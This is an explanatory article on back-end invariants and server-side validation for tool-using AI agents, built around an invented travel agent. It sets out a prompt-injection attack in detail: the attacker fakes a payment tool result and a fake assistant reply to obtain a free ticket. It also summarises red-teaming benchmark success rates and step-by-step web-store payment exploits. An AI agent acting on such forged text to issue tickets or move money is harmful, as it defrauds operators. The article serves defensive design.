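# Back-end invariants and server-side validation for tool-using AI agents

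## What a back-end check is and where it can sit

An AI agent is a language model in a loop that lets it call software tools and read what they return. Agents book flights, issue refunds and delete records through services and databases that often belong to someone other than the agent's developers. Those services and databases are the agent's back end. A back-end check is a fixed test that ordinary software, running in the back end or directly in front of it, applies to a request before it takes effect. For example, the software might check that a payment exists, that the provider approved it and that it matches the order. The result doesn't depend on what the model has concluded from its conversation.

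Engineers worked out most of these ideas before language models, first for shared computers in the 1970s and later for websites. The caller is new. It writes its requests by predicting text and can pick up instructions from almost anything it reads.

### One booking call, from the model to the database

Consider a travel agent that must not issue a ticket without a payment. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an invented one whose ticketing tool, book_flight, takes an offer number, which identifies a flight at a price, and a payment number, which identifies a payment. With the numbers cut to their first eight characters, a call looks roughly like this:

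`book_flight(offer: "3152fa28", payment: "81ba3370")`

A program around the model sends it the conversation and a list of tools, each with a schema (a formal statement of the tool's arguments and their types). The model then writes the call as text, giving the name of a tool and a value for each argument. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself and never receives the tool's code, only the schema and whatever result comes back. In the booking call, the model copied the offer number from a search result and the payment number from a payment result, or from other text in the conversation that looked like one.

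The program around the model, often called the harness, reads this structured text and passes it on. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. In this protocol, the harness contains a client and the flights service is a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the client sends the server a request of type "tools/call" with a tool name and arguments. The client may first show the call to the user and ask for confirmation, which the specification recommends for sensitive operations.

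The flights service receives only two strings and, if it authenticates its callers, the client's credentials. It doesn't receive the conversation or any explanation of why the model treats the passenger as having paid. The service looks up the offer, runs whatever checks its developers wrote, and sends the booking to the database to be stored.

Then the database adds a row for the ticket. The result travels back the same way, and the harness adds it to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. If the harness crashes partway through, the ticket remains in the database.

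Each fact in this story has a system of record, the one database whose entry counts as the truth. For tickets it is the bookings database, and for payments it is the payment provider's ledger. The conversation holds just copies of these facts, so the payment number in the call only tells the service where to look. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the same point about the labels that servers hand out for things like shopping baskets: "a handle is a name, not a capability". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. Anyone can type a payment number, so it proves no such right.

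### Invariants, preconditions and what "deterministic" promises

An invariant is a statement about stored data that must be true after every change, such as "every ticket has one approved payment". A precondition must hold before a particular call can change the data. For example, the ledger must contain an approved payment under the given number before book_flight may run.

I(s) means that the invariant holds in the data s, and P(c, s) means that the precondition of call c holds in s. The designer needs I to be true of the data that c leaves behind whenever I(s) and P(c, s) are both true. If every call that can change the data has this property, and I is true at the start, then I stays true however many calls arrive and in whatever order, provided they run one at a time.

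The "every" in that argument is hard to satisfy because it includes tools that don't issue tickets. A refund can turn a paid ticket into an unpaid one, so even a perfect check on book_flight doesn't protect the invariant from a poorly checked refund tool. Amit's travel agent also has a refund tool, with a rule that a valid cancellation must come first.

Server-side validation means checking a call's arguments in the service that receives it, without trusting the sender's checks. Preconditions are usually tested there. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but a developer could read this as requiring only a test that the payment number is a string of the right length.

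Security writers also use "invariant" more broadly. In *AI Invariants Part 1*, Chris and Rich (2026) use it for any security property of a system that always holds, even when a founder wants an exception. They argue that a model cannot serve as a control point because identical inputs can produce different outputs, whereas the harness is standard software and therefore deterministic. They exclude classifiers, the smaller models that scan prompts for malicious content, for the same reason.

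A deterministic check gives the same verdict for the same call against the same data, but that verdict can be wrong. Suppose the flights service checks only that the payment exists and that its status is "approved". In Amit's account, payment 81ba3370 is an approved payment of $487.50 from an earlier test booking, while offer 3152fa28 costs $602.24. The check would pass the call above every time it was made while the offer was open. In one respect this is worse than an erratic check, because an attacker who finds the gap can rely on it working every time. But an engineer can also find the gap by reading the code, and can test that the repair works.

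A check is only guaranteed to give identical calls the same verdict if the data hasn't changed between them. If the service marks a payment as used after the first call, the second should get a different verdict. But if both calls arrive at the same instant, each may read the record before the other changes it, so both may get the same verdict.

### Four places for the payment rule

A developer who wants to enforce the rule "no ticket without a payment" can put it in the model's instructions, in a gate between the agent and the tool, in the service's own code, or in the database. A gate is a deterministic program that allows or rejects each call the agent proposes.

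| Place | What the rule has to work with | Who can change it | Ways round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's instructions | The whole conversation, including text from strangers, but no ledger except through tool results | The agent's developer, by editing text | Prompt injection, a plain mistake by the model, any program that calls the service directly |
| Gate | The tool's name and arguments, the agent's identity, and any records that someone has connected to it | The team that runs the gate, without touching the tool | Any route to the service that avoids the gate |
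| Service's code | The arguments, the caller's credentials, the service's own records, answers from other services | The team that runs the service, with a new release | Direct writes to the database, or an entry point where the developers left the check out |
| Database | The rows it stores and the change in progress | Whoever may alter the database's structure | An administrator who removes the rule |

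**The model's instructions.** In Amit's example, the payment rule existed only in the model's instructions, and an attacker got a ticket without paying by making the conversation appear to contain a payment. This is a case of prompt injection, in which someone writes text to make the model act against the wishes of its operator or user and places it where the model will read it.

A better-worded instruction doesn't cure prompt injection, and a comparison with SQL injection helps to show why. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the field as data whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no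 equivalent. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, with no boundary between the operator's instructions and, say, a job applicant's CV that contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Training and careful marking of untrusted text make such attacks succeed less often, but he doubts that anything will eliminate them. He asks designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

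One hard constraint works at the model itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* describes a setting that restricts text generation so that a call's arguments always fit the tool's schema. This easily prevents malformed calls, but it doesn't catch an invented payment number, which fits the schema as well as a real one.

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a gate that checks a purchasing agent's calls against a policy. The policy caps invoices at $50,000, accepts only vendors from an approved registry and escalates invoices above $10,000 to a human. When the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1,200,000, the gate discards the call and notifies a person. The gate only compares the call with the policy, which is much easier than recognising a well-disguised malicious instruction, and does not try to find out whether an attacker was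 behind the proposal.

The article sets two conditions. The call must arrive in structured form, since only another model could interpret free prose, and the gate must not use a second model to judge whether the action looks dangerous, since an attacker can fool that model too. Gates are also convenient to run because, as AWS points out, a team can audit and change rules at the gateway without redeploying the tools.

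The simplest gates, which see only a call's arguments, can't apply the payment rule to a booking. An invoice call includes its amount, so a gate can compare it with a cap, but the book_flight call has only two opaque numbers and no price, so the gate must look both numbers up. O'Reilly's article recommends this kind of lookup where it matters, with the gate checking a proposed transfer against the balance in the system of record, regardless of any figure given in an email. But a gate that queries the ledger on each call partly duplicates the flights service, and it is weaker because a second agent, or a staff script with its own connection, may bypass it.

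**The service's own code.** AWS would put checks here if they involve relations between fields, the state of outside systems, or values the model can't know. The payment rule involves all three. The service can look up the payment in the ledger, compare the amount with its own price for the offer, and reject the request if either check fails. This applies to every caller of that entry point, whether it is an agent, a website or a person using a command line. The practical difficulty is that the company behind the agent may not own the service. If an airline runs the flights service, the travel agent's company can't change its code, and a gate may be the strongest check it can add.

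A database can reject a second ticket with the same payment number, even if the service writing to it doesn't check for duplicates. But it can only compare rows with other rows it holds. If the payments are in another company's ledger, the bookings database can't distinguish an approved payment from a made-up number unless a service has first copied the ledger entry into it.

A rule enforced closer to the data is harder to bypass but has less context to work with. For the travel agent, this suggests enforcing the payment rule in the service, with the database as a backstop for the part it can express. The sentence in the model's instructions is still worth having because it prevents many pointless calls, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard against issuing a ticket without payment.

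### The older principles

Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about shared computers, use an airline as one of their examples. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. This illustrates least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of rights the job requires. A travel agent built on a language model shouldn't have the right to write to the payment ledger, because it doesn't need it. Least privilege limits the damage a fooled model can do, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular booking is legitimate, because the agent needs the right to issue tickets to do its job.

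Their principle of complete mediation applies more directly to the payment problem. It requires that every access to every object be checked for authority, and it holds that designers should be skeptical of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A line in the conversation saying that a payment went through is a remembered result, and an unreliable one, because anyone who can add text to the conversation can write it.

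In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared commercial and military security policies and shifted attention from who may access data to how anyone may change it. Their main concern was fraud and error in business records. In their model, users change data only through "well-formed transactions", which are procedures that someone has certified to take the records from one valid state to another, as double-entry bookkeeping does with accounts. This is the scheme of invariants and preconditions described above. They also required any procedure that accepts outside input to handle every possible value, either by converting it to valid data or by rejecting it.

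Web developers have a blunter version of this principle, which is that a server should never rely on checks made by the client. A website's front end runs in the visitor's browser, and MDN's *Input validation*, a reference page for web developers, warns that an attacker can bypass it and send requests straight to the server. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a user's address. The client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, and the server assumes this order always holds. An attacker can remove the login step from the client and change any user's address. The travel agent has the same flaw, with payment in place of login and booking in place of the address change.

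The model resembles a web client in that outsiders can influence the content of its requests. A visitor can put anything into a form field, and a stranger whose web page the model reads can influence what goes into a tool call, which then reaches the service under the agent's valid credentials. David C concludes that, in the worst case, connecting a tool to a model amounts to giving an attacker direct access to the tool. AWS notes that a model's ordinary reasoning can also produce malformed arguments without an attacker, and lists validating what users type but not what the agent generates as a common error. The comparison with a client is not exact, because the model may run on the operator's own machines, the client in the Model Context Protocol is the software around the model, and a prompt injection doesn't modify code as an attacker does with a browser.

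Client-side checks are still useful. MITRE recommends keeping them and repeating them on the server, partly because a request that the client should have stopped is a sign of tampering. For the travel agent, a book_flight call with a payment number that isn't in the ledger means that either the model has made a mistake or someone is feeding it false text. The service can refuse the ticket and log the attempt.

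## A worked case: a ticket issued without a payment

Amit, a security researcher at the network and security company Akamai, published a scenario in July 2026 in which a flights service issues a ticket against a payment number that doesn't belong to any payment, and nothing reports an error. The travel agent in the scenario, Varda, has a main agent that talks to the customer and passes work to two subagents, which are also language-model agents but have narrower jobs. One reads travel websites and the other looks up company documents. Three servers offer tools for flights, payments and email. A single database cluster stores the bookings and the payment transactions.

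Varda's instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, but they don't specify which record. In practice, the model checks the conversation. The payments server has a get_payment tool, but none of the rules Amit lists requires the model to use it.

### How the false payment gets through

The attacker first has to find out what to fake, and can learn most of it by asking politely. Varda's refusals, and its answers about what must happen before a booking, reveal the payment rule almost word for word. Further probing reveals the names of the tools and their arguments. The attacker then makes an ordinary booking with a real or test card and asks to see what the payment tool returned. The result has six fields, including a status and an amount that equals the fare. Payment 81ba3370 comes from this step.

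The attacker has to search, fake the payment and book in one session, because an offer number expires after a short time and the false result must show the current fare. The chat window doesn't display offer numbers, but Varda provides them on request because its developers hadn't classed them as sensitive.

The attacker now has offer 3152fa28, at $602.24, and types text into the chat that imitates two messages. One looks like output from the payment tool and reports an approved payment of $602.24 under an invented number. The other looks like Varda's reply, acknowledging the payment and saying it will book the flight, so that Varda appears to have already decided to book. The attacker then asks for the ticket and gives the passenger's details. The model treats the fake payment as satisfying its rule and calls book_flight.

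The flights server receives a live offer number and a payment number in the right format. It cannot look up the payment, so it stores the booking and returns a confirmation. Amit adds that the same passage could appear on a web page that the trip-planning subagent reads, so nobody would need to type it into the chat.

### Nobody looked the number up

No component of Varda malfunctioned. The developers of the flights server left the payment check to the agent. The agent's developers wrote the check into its instructions, and the model applied those instructions to a conversation that a stranger could write to. The payments server's data would have shown that there was no payment, but no program queried it. Each team could believe that the check existed, because another part of the system was supposed to make it.

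The fix would have been easy, because Varda's payment transactions are in the same cluster as its bookings and the data needed to reject the ticket was already there. Amit proposes that the flights server look up the payment number before it issues anything. A lookup alone would catch an invented number, but it wouldn't prevent the reuse of a real one such as 81ba3370.

The booking is a silent wrong state, meaning stored data that breaks the policy although no tool reported an error. A log of Varda's tool calls would show a flight search followed by a successful booking. The only sign of trouble would be a missing payment call, which someone would have to think to look for.

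### What an invented system can prove

Amit doesn't say which model runs Varda or how often the false exchange works. He writes that such attacks "are not theoretical", but he names no company that has lost a ticket or a payment this way. His employer, Akamai, sells Firewall for AI, a monitoring product that the article recommends. The advice about back-end checks is easier to trust, since a company can follow it without buying anything from Akamai.

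Varda's claim that a language model cannot tell its own earlier messages from text supplied by an attacker is too strong if it means that the trick always works. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, tested several ready-made attack templates on newer models. Against GPT-5.1, they succeeded in 0.5% to 5.0% of cases. The completion attack, which falsely presents the original request as already answered and then adds a new one, succeeded in 1.7% of cases. This attack is close to what Varda's attacker does. Attacks written by hand to fit the scenario reached 5.6%. These figures are only a rough guide to Varda's case, because his attacker copies the exact form of a result that the system has produced before.

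The only uncertainty is whether the model makes the call. If it does, the flights server will confirm the booking, which we can tell from the design without an experiment. It would do the same if the model had merely mixed up two payment numbers.

### Web stores had the same defect

Better evidence, including delivered parcels, comes from before agents existed. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examined web stores that took payment through PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The store's server tracks the order, the payment company's server tracks the money, and the shopper's browser carries many of the messages between them. The attacker in the study is a shopper who can call both companies' public interfaces in any sequence and with any values.

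The researchers began by writing down the invariant that a checkout should preserve. A store may mark an item as paid if and only if four things hold:

- The store owns the item.
- The payment is certain to go from the shopper's account to the store's.
- The payment is for this item, and for only one piece of it.
- The amount equals the price.

They then looked for ways to break it. One flaw was in NopCommerce, a popular open-source program for running a store, when it took payments through a service called PayPal Standard:

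1. The shopper orders an item for $17.76. The store saves the order as pending and sends the browser to PayPal with the order number and the price.
2. The shopper changes the price in that message to $1.76 and pays it.
3. PayPal records a genuine payment of $1.76 and sends the browser back to the store with a transaction number.
4. The store's server contacts PayPal directly and asks for the details of the transaction. PayPal returns the order number and the amount.
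5. The store finds the order, sees that it is pending and marks it as paid. It never compares the amounts.

Unlike Varda's flights server, this store looked up the payment in the system of record, but it used only part of the result. The invoice in the store's own records showed a payment of $17.76.

Another flaw affected the same software when it used Amazon Simple Pay. Here the store and Amazon sign their messages, so a shopper can't alter a price on the way. The attacker gets round this by also being a merchant. In the researchers' example the honest store belongs to Jeff, and the attacker opens an Amazon seller account under the name Mark:

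1. The attacker places an order at Jeff's store, which replies with a signed payment request. The attacker throws it away.
2. The attacker writes a new request with the same order number and amount, signs it as Mark, and gives Jeff's store as the address to return to after payment.
3. Amazon verifies Mark's signature, takes the money from the attacker's buyer account and credits it to Mark. The attacker has paid himself.
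4. Amazon sends the browser to Jeff's store with a signed message that the order has been paid.
5. Jeff's store verifies Amazon's signature, finds a pending order with that number and marks it as paid.

Every signature in this sequence is genuine. Amazon confirmed a payment to Mark, and Jeff's software treated it as a payment to Jeff. The confirmation contained the payee's email address, but Amazon had never told merchants to check it, and NopCommerce didn't collect the store owner's address to compare it with.

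The other flaws had the same general shape. Several were in Interspire, a commercial program that more than 15,000 businesses used:

| Store software or site, and payment service | What the shopper really paid for | What the store concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interspire, PayPal Express | A cheap order | The shopper had paid for a different, expensive order |
| Interspire, PayPal Standard | One order | The shopper had paid for any number of later orders at the same price |
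| Interspire, Google Checkout | The basket as it was at checkout | The shopper had paid for everything added to the basket since |
| Interspire, Amazon Simple Pay | Nothing | Amazon had confirmed a payment, although the shopper had signed the message |
| Buy.com, PayPal Express | One order | The shopper had paid for a second order, submitted with the first payment's token |
| JR.com, Checkout by Amazon | An item at a price of the shopper's choosing | The shopper had paid the proper price |

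Interspire's flaw with Amazon Simple Pay is the closest to the Varda case, because the shopper forges the confirmation and the store never checks who signed it. Amazon's own code for verifying signatures had a related defect. Each signed message included the web address of the certificate needed to check the signature, and the code fetched whatever certificate it found there. An attacker could sign a message, point to their own certificate and pass the check. Varda's model made a similar mistake when it looked for proof of payment in text written by the person claiming to have paid.

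Wang and colleagues tested the flaws on live stores, with advice from a university lawyer, and later paid what they owed, returned the goods or cancelled the orders. They placed at least eight orders, and only one store noticed a problem. It was a small purse shop that had received $17.41 for a $27.15 order, and the researchers suspected that someone there had spotted the shortfall by chance. Buy.com sent them a $5.99 alcohol tester without receiving payment. When they wrote to explain that they hadn't paid, customer service replied that, according to its records, it had billed them. The affected companies later fixed all the flaws.

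The researchers also tested how hard such flaws are to rule out. They translated part of Interspire's checkout into a simplified program and used a verification tool called Poirot to search for sequences of calls that broke the invariant. Searching sequences of up to six calls, it found every flaw they had found by hand in that code, in about six minutes for each payment service. It also found an easier version of one attack. They then repaired the flaws in the simplified program and ran the tool again. With all four payment services included, it could rule out attacks of up to five calls, but it ran out of memory at six. Many of the known attacks took five or six calls, so this left little safety margin. The tool could also check only the invariant it was given. That invariant didn't tie an item to the store that owned it, so the tool couldn't have revealed the flaw at JR.com.

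### How often agents give in

An attacker in 2011 needed software to intercept and edit browser traffic, but a convincing story may be enough against an agent. Several groups have measured how often this works.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) studies customers who try to talk an agent into breaking its company's policy for their own benefit. It builds on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and talks to an agent that has tools and a written policy. τ-bench scores the agent by the final state of the database. In CRAFT, the paper's multi-agent attack system, a planner studies the policy and works out a persuasive approach, and another component conducts the conversation and adapts to the replies. The approach typically involves a false premise that would make the customer eligible for something the policy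 forbids.

CRAFT reached a success rate of 70%. It did better than emotional manipulation, coercion and "DAN" prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules. Some simple defences helped but left the agents open to attack.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran CRAFT against an airline agent based on GPT 5.4, with 20 tasks and four runs of each. The attacks succeeded in 20% of the runs. Two guards, each using a second language model to check the agent's conduct against the policy, reduced this to 12.5% and 8.7%, or 10 and 7 runs out of 80. The drop from 70% to 20% is not a clean measure of progress, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the success rate also depends on how well the attacking model carries out the attack.

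*PolicyGuard* (2026), by the same team, includes a test closer to Varda, in which a false note planted in a tool's output claimed that the request already had approval. Without a guard, a call that changed data got through in 11 of 96 runs where the policy forbade it, compared with 2 of 96 with a guard that worked from a checklist. The guard is instructed to trust only values that tool results confirm, whatever the customer claims. This is a sensible rule against ordinary lies, but Varda's attacker disguises a customer's claim as a tool result, so the guard would have to recognise the imitation.

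CRAFT's planner can read the policy, which most fraudsters cannot do. Varda's attacker had to discover the rule by asking. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu et al., 2026) tests attackers in that position. Its simulated customers of a retail company see neither the policy nor the list of tools, and they change tactics whenever the agent resists. Averaged over six models, these attacks raised the failure rate by 17.5% compared with four earlier attack methods. The rate rose by a further 17% when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest task in the same conversation. Not every failure is a forbidden action, because an agent also fails if it resists the attack but then wrongly refuses a legitimate request at the end. The two defences tested cut the failure rate by only 8% to 9%.

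Banking agents did worse still in *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), where four models safely handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 fraudulent calls. They did worst on the nine money-mule cases, in which the caller wants to move someone else's money through an account. No model handled more than two of these safely. The results are preliminary, and the four models didn't include a flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each model had one attempt at each task, and the same small model played the fraudster and graded the transcripts. No program checked what had happened in the database, so the grader could have passed a conversation that sounded careful but included a forbidden transfer.

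These rates vary too much between experiments to predict how often Varda would issue the free ticket. But even a low rate would be a poor defence, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 5.6% measured for GPT-5.1, the chance over twenty attempts would be about 68%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that has rejected a story once may well reject it again, but an attacker can also change the story. A lookup in the payment records would reject an invented payment number on every attempt, however good the story was.

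## Checking the arguments of a call

The lookup that catches an invented payment number would still accept a real one used for the wrong booking. To catch both, the flights server has to check six things before it issues a ticket: form, existence, ownership, agreement, status and freshness.

### Six layers for book_flight

Suppose a customer named Ana has signed in and wants the flight under offer 3152fa28, which costs $602.24. The first layer checks the form of the call. The offer number and the payment number must have the right length and characters, and the passenger's date of birth must be a real date in the past. If the tool took a cabin class, the server would accept only the classes on a fixed list. A tool's schema can express most of these rules. AWS also advises developers to make every schema reject arguments that it doesn't list. Without that rule, a call could carry an extra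 field, such as a discount, that later code might apply by mistake.

A tool call can fit its schema and still contain false arguments. A setting that forces the arguments to fit the schema blocks any token (a short piece of text) that would break it, but still allows any payment number with the right pattern, real or invented. The constraint may even encourage invention, because a model that doesn't have a required payment number can only complete the call by writing something that looks like one. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) similarly distinguishes a call that has the right shape from one that has permission to run. It is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard.

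The second layer therefore looks up both numbers. The offer must be in the flights service's records and still open, and the payment must be in the payment system. This check rejects invented numbers, but Ana could still use the payment number from a receipt that her colleague Ben forwarded to her. Ben's payment exists and would pass, so a third layer has to check that the payment belongs to the signed-in customer.

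Payment 81ba3370 from Amit's account passes the first three layers if Ana made it. But it was $487.50 for an earlier booking. The fourth layer compares the payment with the offer. The amount, the currency and the merchant who received the money must match, and the payment must be for this offer and not for, say, a hotel room at the same price. The server has to take the price from its own record of the offer, never from the call. It should also compare amounts in whole cents, because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately.

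Ana could then pay $602.24 for the right offer, get a refund and present the payment number anyway. The amount, currency and merchant in the record would still match. The fifth layer requires that the payment was approved and that none of it has been refunded. It checks both conditions because a payment system may leave the original entry as "approved" and record the refund separately.

Finally, Ana could make a valid booking and then send the same payment number again with a second passenger's name. Nothing about the payment has changed, so it passes the first five layers. The sixth layer rejects a payment that already has a booking. (If the two calls arrive at the same instant, this layer needs help from the database.)

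As a single condition, with u for the signed-in customer, o for the offer, p for the payment and t for the current time:

```
allow(u, o, p, t) =
      o and p have the right form
  AND o is in Offers  AND  t < o.expiry
  AND p is in Payments
  AND p.payer = u
  AND p.amount = o.price  AND  p.currency = o.currency
  AND p.payee = o.seller  AND  p.offer = o
  AND p.status = "approved"  AND  p.refunded = 0
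  AND no booking in Bookings has payment p
```

If any line is false, the server issues no ticket. The five calls below show how the condition works, all for offer 3152fa28 with Ana signed in. The first payment comes from Amit, with Ana as the payer, and the others are made up. In every case the agency received the money and refunded none of it.

| Call | Payment number | What the records hold | Existence check alone | Full condition |
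| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81ba3370 | $487.50 from Ana, approved, used for an earlier flight | Ticket | Refused: amount, offer, already used |
| 2 | 5d17e6b0 | $602.24 from Ana, approved, for a hotel | Ticket | Refused: offer |
| 3 | 4c7e09d3 | 602.24 Canadian dollars from Ana, approved, for this offer | Ticket | Refused: currency |
| 4 | 6eb3f148 | $602.24 from Ana, approved, for this offer, unused | Ticket | Ticket |
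| 5 | 6eb3f148 | The same payment, now used by call 4 | Ticket | Refused: already used |

A server that checked only that a payment exists would issue five tickets, although Ana has properly paid for only one. All four payments are real, so no test for forged numbers would catch the other four calls.

The condition also depends on what the payment system stores. The payment result in Amit's article has six fields, and none of them gives the payer, the payee, the currency or the order. If Varda's records hold nothing more, the flights server can check the amount and the status and search its own bookings for an earlier use of the payment, but it can't apply the rest of the condition. The developers would also have to change the payment tool to record the customer and the offer number when the customer pays.

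### Four facts that stores failed to confirm

Wang and colleagues found the web-store flaws they reported in 2011 largely by reading code and messages by hand. In *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities in E-Commerce Applications*, Sun, Xu and Su (2014) built a program to search a store's code for such flaws. They started from four facts that a merchant must confirm before accepting an order: the order number, the total, the currency and the merchant account that receives the money. They added attacks on the currency to those that researchers already knew about.

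The program follows the possible paths through the checkout code without running the store. It assumes that anything from the shopper's browser could have any value and starts by marking all four facts as untrusted. When the code compares one of them with a trusted value, such as the store's record of the order total, the program removes the mark. If a path reaches the order confirmation page with any of the facts still marked, the program reports a flaw.

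The researchers ran it on 22 payment modules, which are add-ons that connect a store to a payment company. It found flaws in 12 of them, and 11 of the flaws were new. They then bought three products from live shops to confirm that the attacks worked, and paid the shops in full afterwards:

- They got a notebook from the Ubuntu shop for less than its price by changing the currency from pounds to US dollars and leaving the number alone.
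- They got a diaper game package from a baby-products shop for nothing by replaying the confirmation of an earlier order.
- They got three pieces of chocolate by replacing the shop's merchant number with their own, so that they paid themselves.

One of the flawed modules, for the payment company Luottokunta, had already had a repair. An earlier version let shoppers tamper with the order number, the total and the merchant number. The new version checked a confirmation code, which the payment company calculated from a secret it shared with the store, the price, the order number and the merchant number. A shopper could still get a second order free:

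1. The shopper places order 1001 and pays for it, but changes the return address in the payment request so that the confirmation code goes to a server the shopper controls.
2. The shopper places order 1002 at the same price and doesn't pay.
3. The shopper sends the store the order number 1001 with the code for order 1001.
4. The store recalculates the code. It takes the price from its own record of order 1002 but the order number from the shopper's message. The two codes match, and the store accepts order 1002.

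The store included the order number in its check but never compared that number with the order it was about to accept. The code proved only that someone had paid that price for order 1001. A flights server would make a similar mistake if book_flight took an amount as an argument and the server compared the payment with that amount. An attacker could then present a small payment and pass a matching amount.

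The program can miss flaws that matter more for an agent than for a shop. It treats a value as safe once the store has written it to its database, because Sun and colleagues assume that an employee will look at the order before shipping and notice anything odd. But nobody looks at an electronic ticket before the server issues it. They also assume that the payment companies' systems are secure.

### Finding out what the customer paid

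The flights server can get the facts about a payment by querying the payment system, receiving a signed notification from it, or accepting a signed receipt that the customer or the agent passes on.

The most direct check is a query, in which the server sends the payment number over a secure connection to an address in its own configuration and gets back the current record. The NopCommerce store in Wang and colleagues' study did this and still lost money, because its code never compared the amount in the record with the price. The record can also go out of date if a refund follows a moment later. If the payment system is down, the server has to refuse or hold the booking, which loses sales, but letting bookings through would give attackers a reason to cause an outage.

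With a notification, the payment company's server calls the flights server when a payment completes. The flights server keeps a local copy of the record, so it can check a booking even when the payment company is unreachable. But anyone who knows the receiving address can send it a message, so the server must verify the signature before it uses anything in the message. Messages can also arrive late, twice or not at all. If a refund notice is lost, the local copy will still show an approved payment.

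A signed receipt travels through the customer's browser or the agent's conversation. The signature lets the server detect alteration, even if a model has copied the receipt, but the server must still compare every signed field with its own records, as the Luottokunta case shows. It must also record which receipts it has accepted, because the holder can present a receipt again. A receipt can't show a refund made after the payment company signed it.

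Signing with a shared secret carries another risk, which Sun and colleagues call an exposed signed token. A store signs its payment request and puts the signature in a hidden field of the web page, and the shopper's browser sends it to the payment company. If the payment company signs its confirmation using the same formula, the shopper can copy the store's own signature from the page and send it back to the store as proof of payment. The payment company could prevent this by signing with a private key that only it holds, provided the store checks the signature against the right public key.

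The query is the obvious choice for Varda, which keeps payments and bookings in one cluster. A company that depends on an outside payment provider may want both notifications and a query just before it issues the ticket.

### Whose authority the call uses

The ownership layer compares the payer with the signed-in customer, so it works only if the server can reliably identify that customer. Suppose a developer adds a customer number to the arguments of book_flight, and the model fills it in from the conversation. If Ana writes that she is Ben and gives his customer number, the server will compare Ben's payment with Ben's number and find a match, even though Ana is the one signed in.

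The customer's identity should instead come from the sign-in. When Ana logs in, the agency's software issues a token, a piece of data that the flights server can verify. The harness attaches the token to each request outside the arguments, and the server reads the customer number from it. The model never needs to see the token, so no text in the conversation can change it. Permissions should also come from outside the arguments, because the server can't rely on a field called "approved_by_manager" if the model supplies the value.

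The programmer Norm Hardy described a case of this problem in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it acts for one party with the authority of another and has no way to determine which authority a given request should use. His remedy was the capability, which joins the name of an object to the right to use it.

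A travel agent becomes a confused deputy if it connects to the payment system through a single account that can read everyone's payments. If Ana supplies Ben's payment number, the lookup succeeds because the agent's account has access to his payment, even though Ana doesn't. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an equivalent case in which a tool that should read only the current user's documents connects with a privileged account that can open all users' files. OWASP advises carrying out each action in the context of the specific user, with the fewest privileges the action needs.

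Chains of agents make this harder. If a support agent passes a refund request to a finance agent, and the refund service receives only the finance agent's identity, the service can't check whether the person who started the chain had any right to a refund. Each agent has to pass on the original user's identity with the request.

An agent acting for the right user can still have too much access. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* describes a vice president of finance who asks an agent to check the day's meetings. If the agent receives the executive's full access to the service, it can also read every email and change the calendar. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has an interest in the problem, but the point doesn't depend on its products. Limiting which tools the agent may call doesn't help here, because the calendar tool itself has the excess access. Narrower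 tokens would help, although they can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs.

### What OWASP and the protocol ask for

OWASP recommends that developers enforce authorization in downstream systems, rather than rely on a model to decide whether an action is allowed, and validate every request against security policy. It also recommends having a person approve high-impact actions and using narrow tools instead of open-ended ones, because a tool that writes one file is safer than a tool that runs any command.

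OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which includes tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool for destructive ends, and identity and privilege abuse (OWASP, 2025). According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the identity entry covers confused deputies and recommends authorizing each action and granting permissions that last only for a particular task.

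Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP published a new version of its list of top security risks for language-model applications on August 4, 2026. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Improper output handling, which covers failures to validate a model's output before other software uses it, fell from fifth place to tenth, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. This drop isn't a reason to neglect argument checks, because the ranking draws on practitioners' opinions and the two entries overlap, since an unchecked argument is one way for an agent to do more than it should.

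OWASP's advice concentrates on who may do what. That covers the ownership layer, but Ana may book a flight and use her own payment, and she still shouldn't get a $602.24 ticket for $487.50. Before a system can "validate against security policies", someone has to write the policy, including the comparison of amounts and the rule against reuse.

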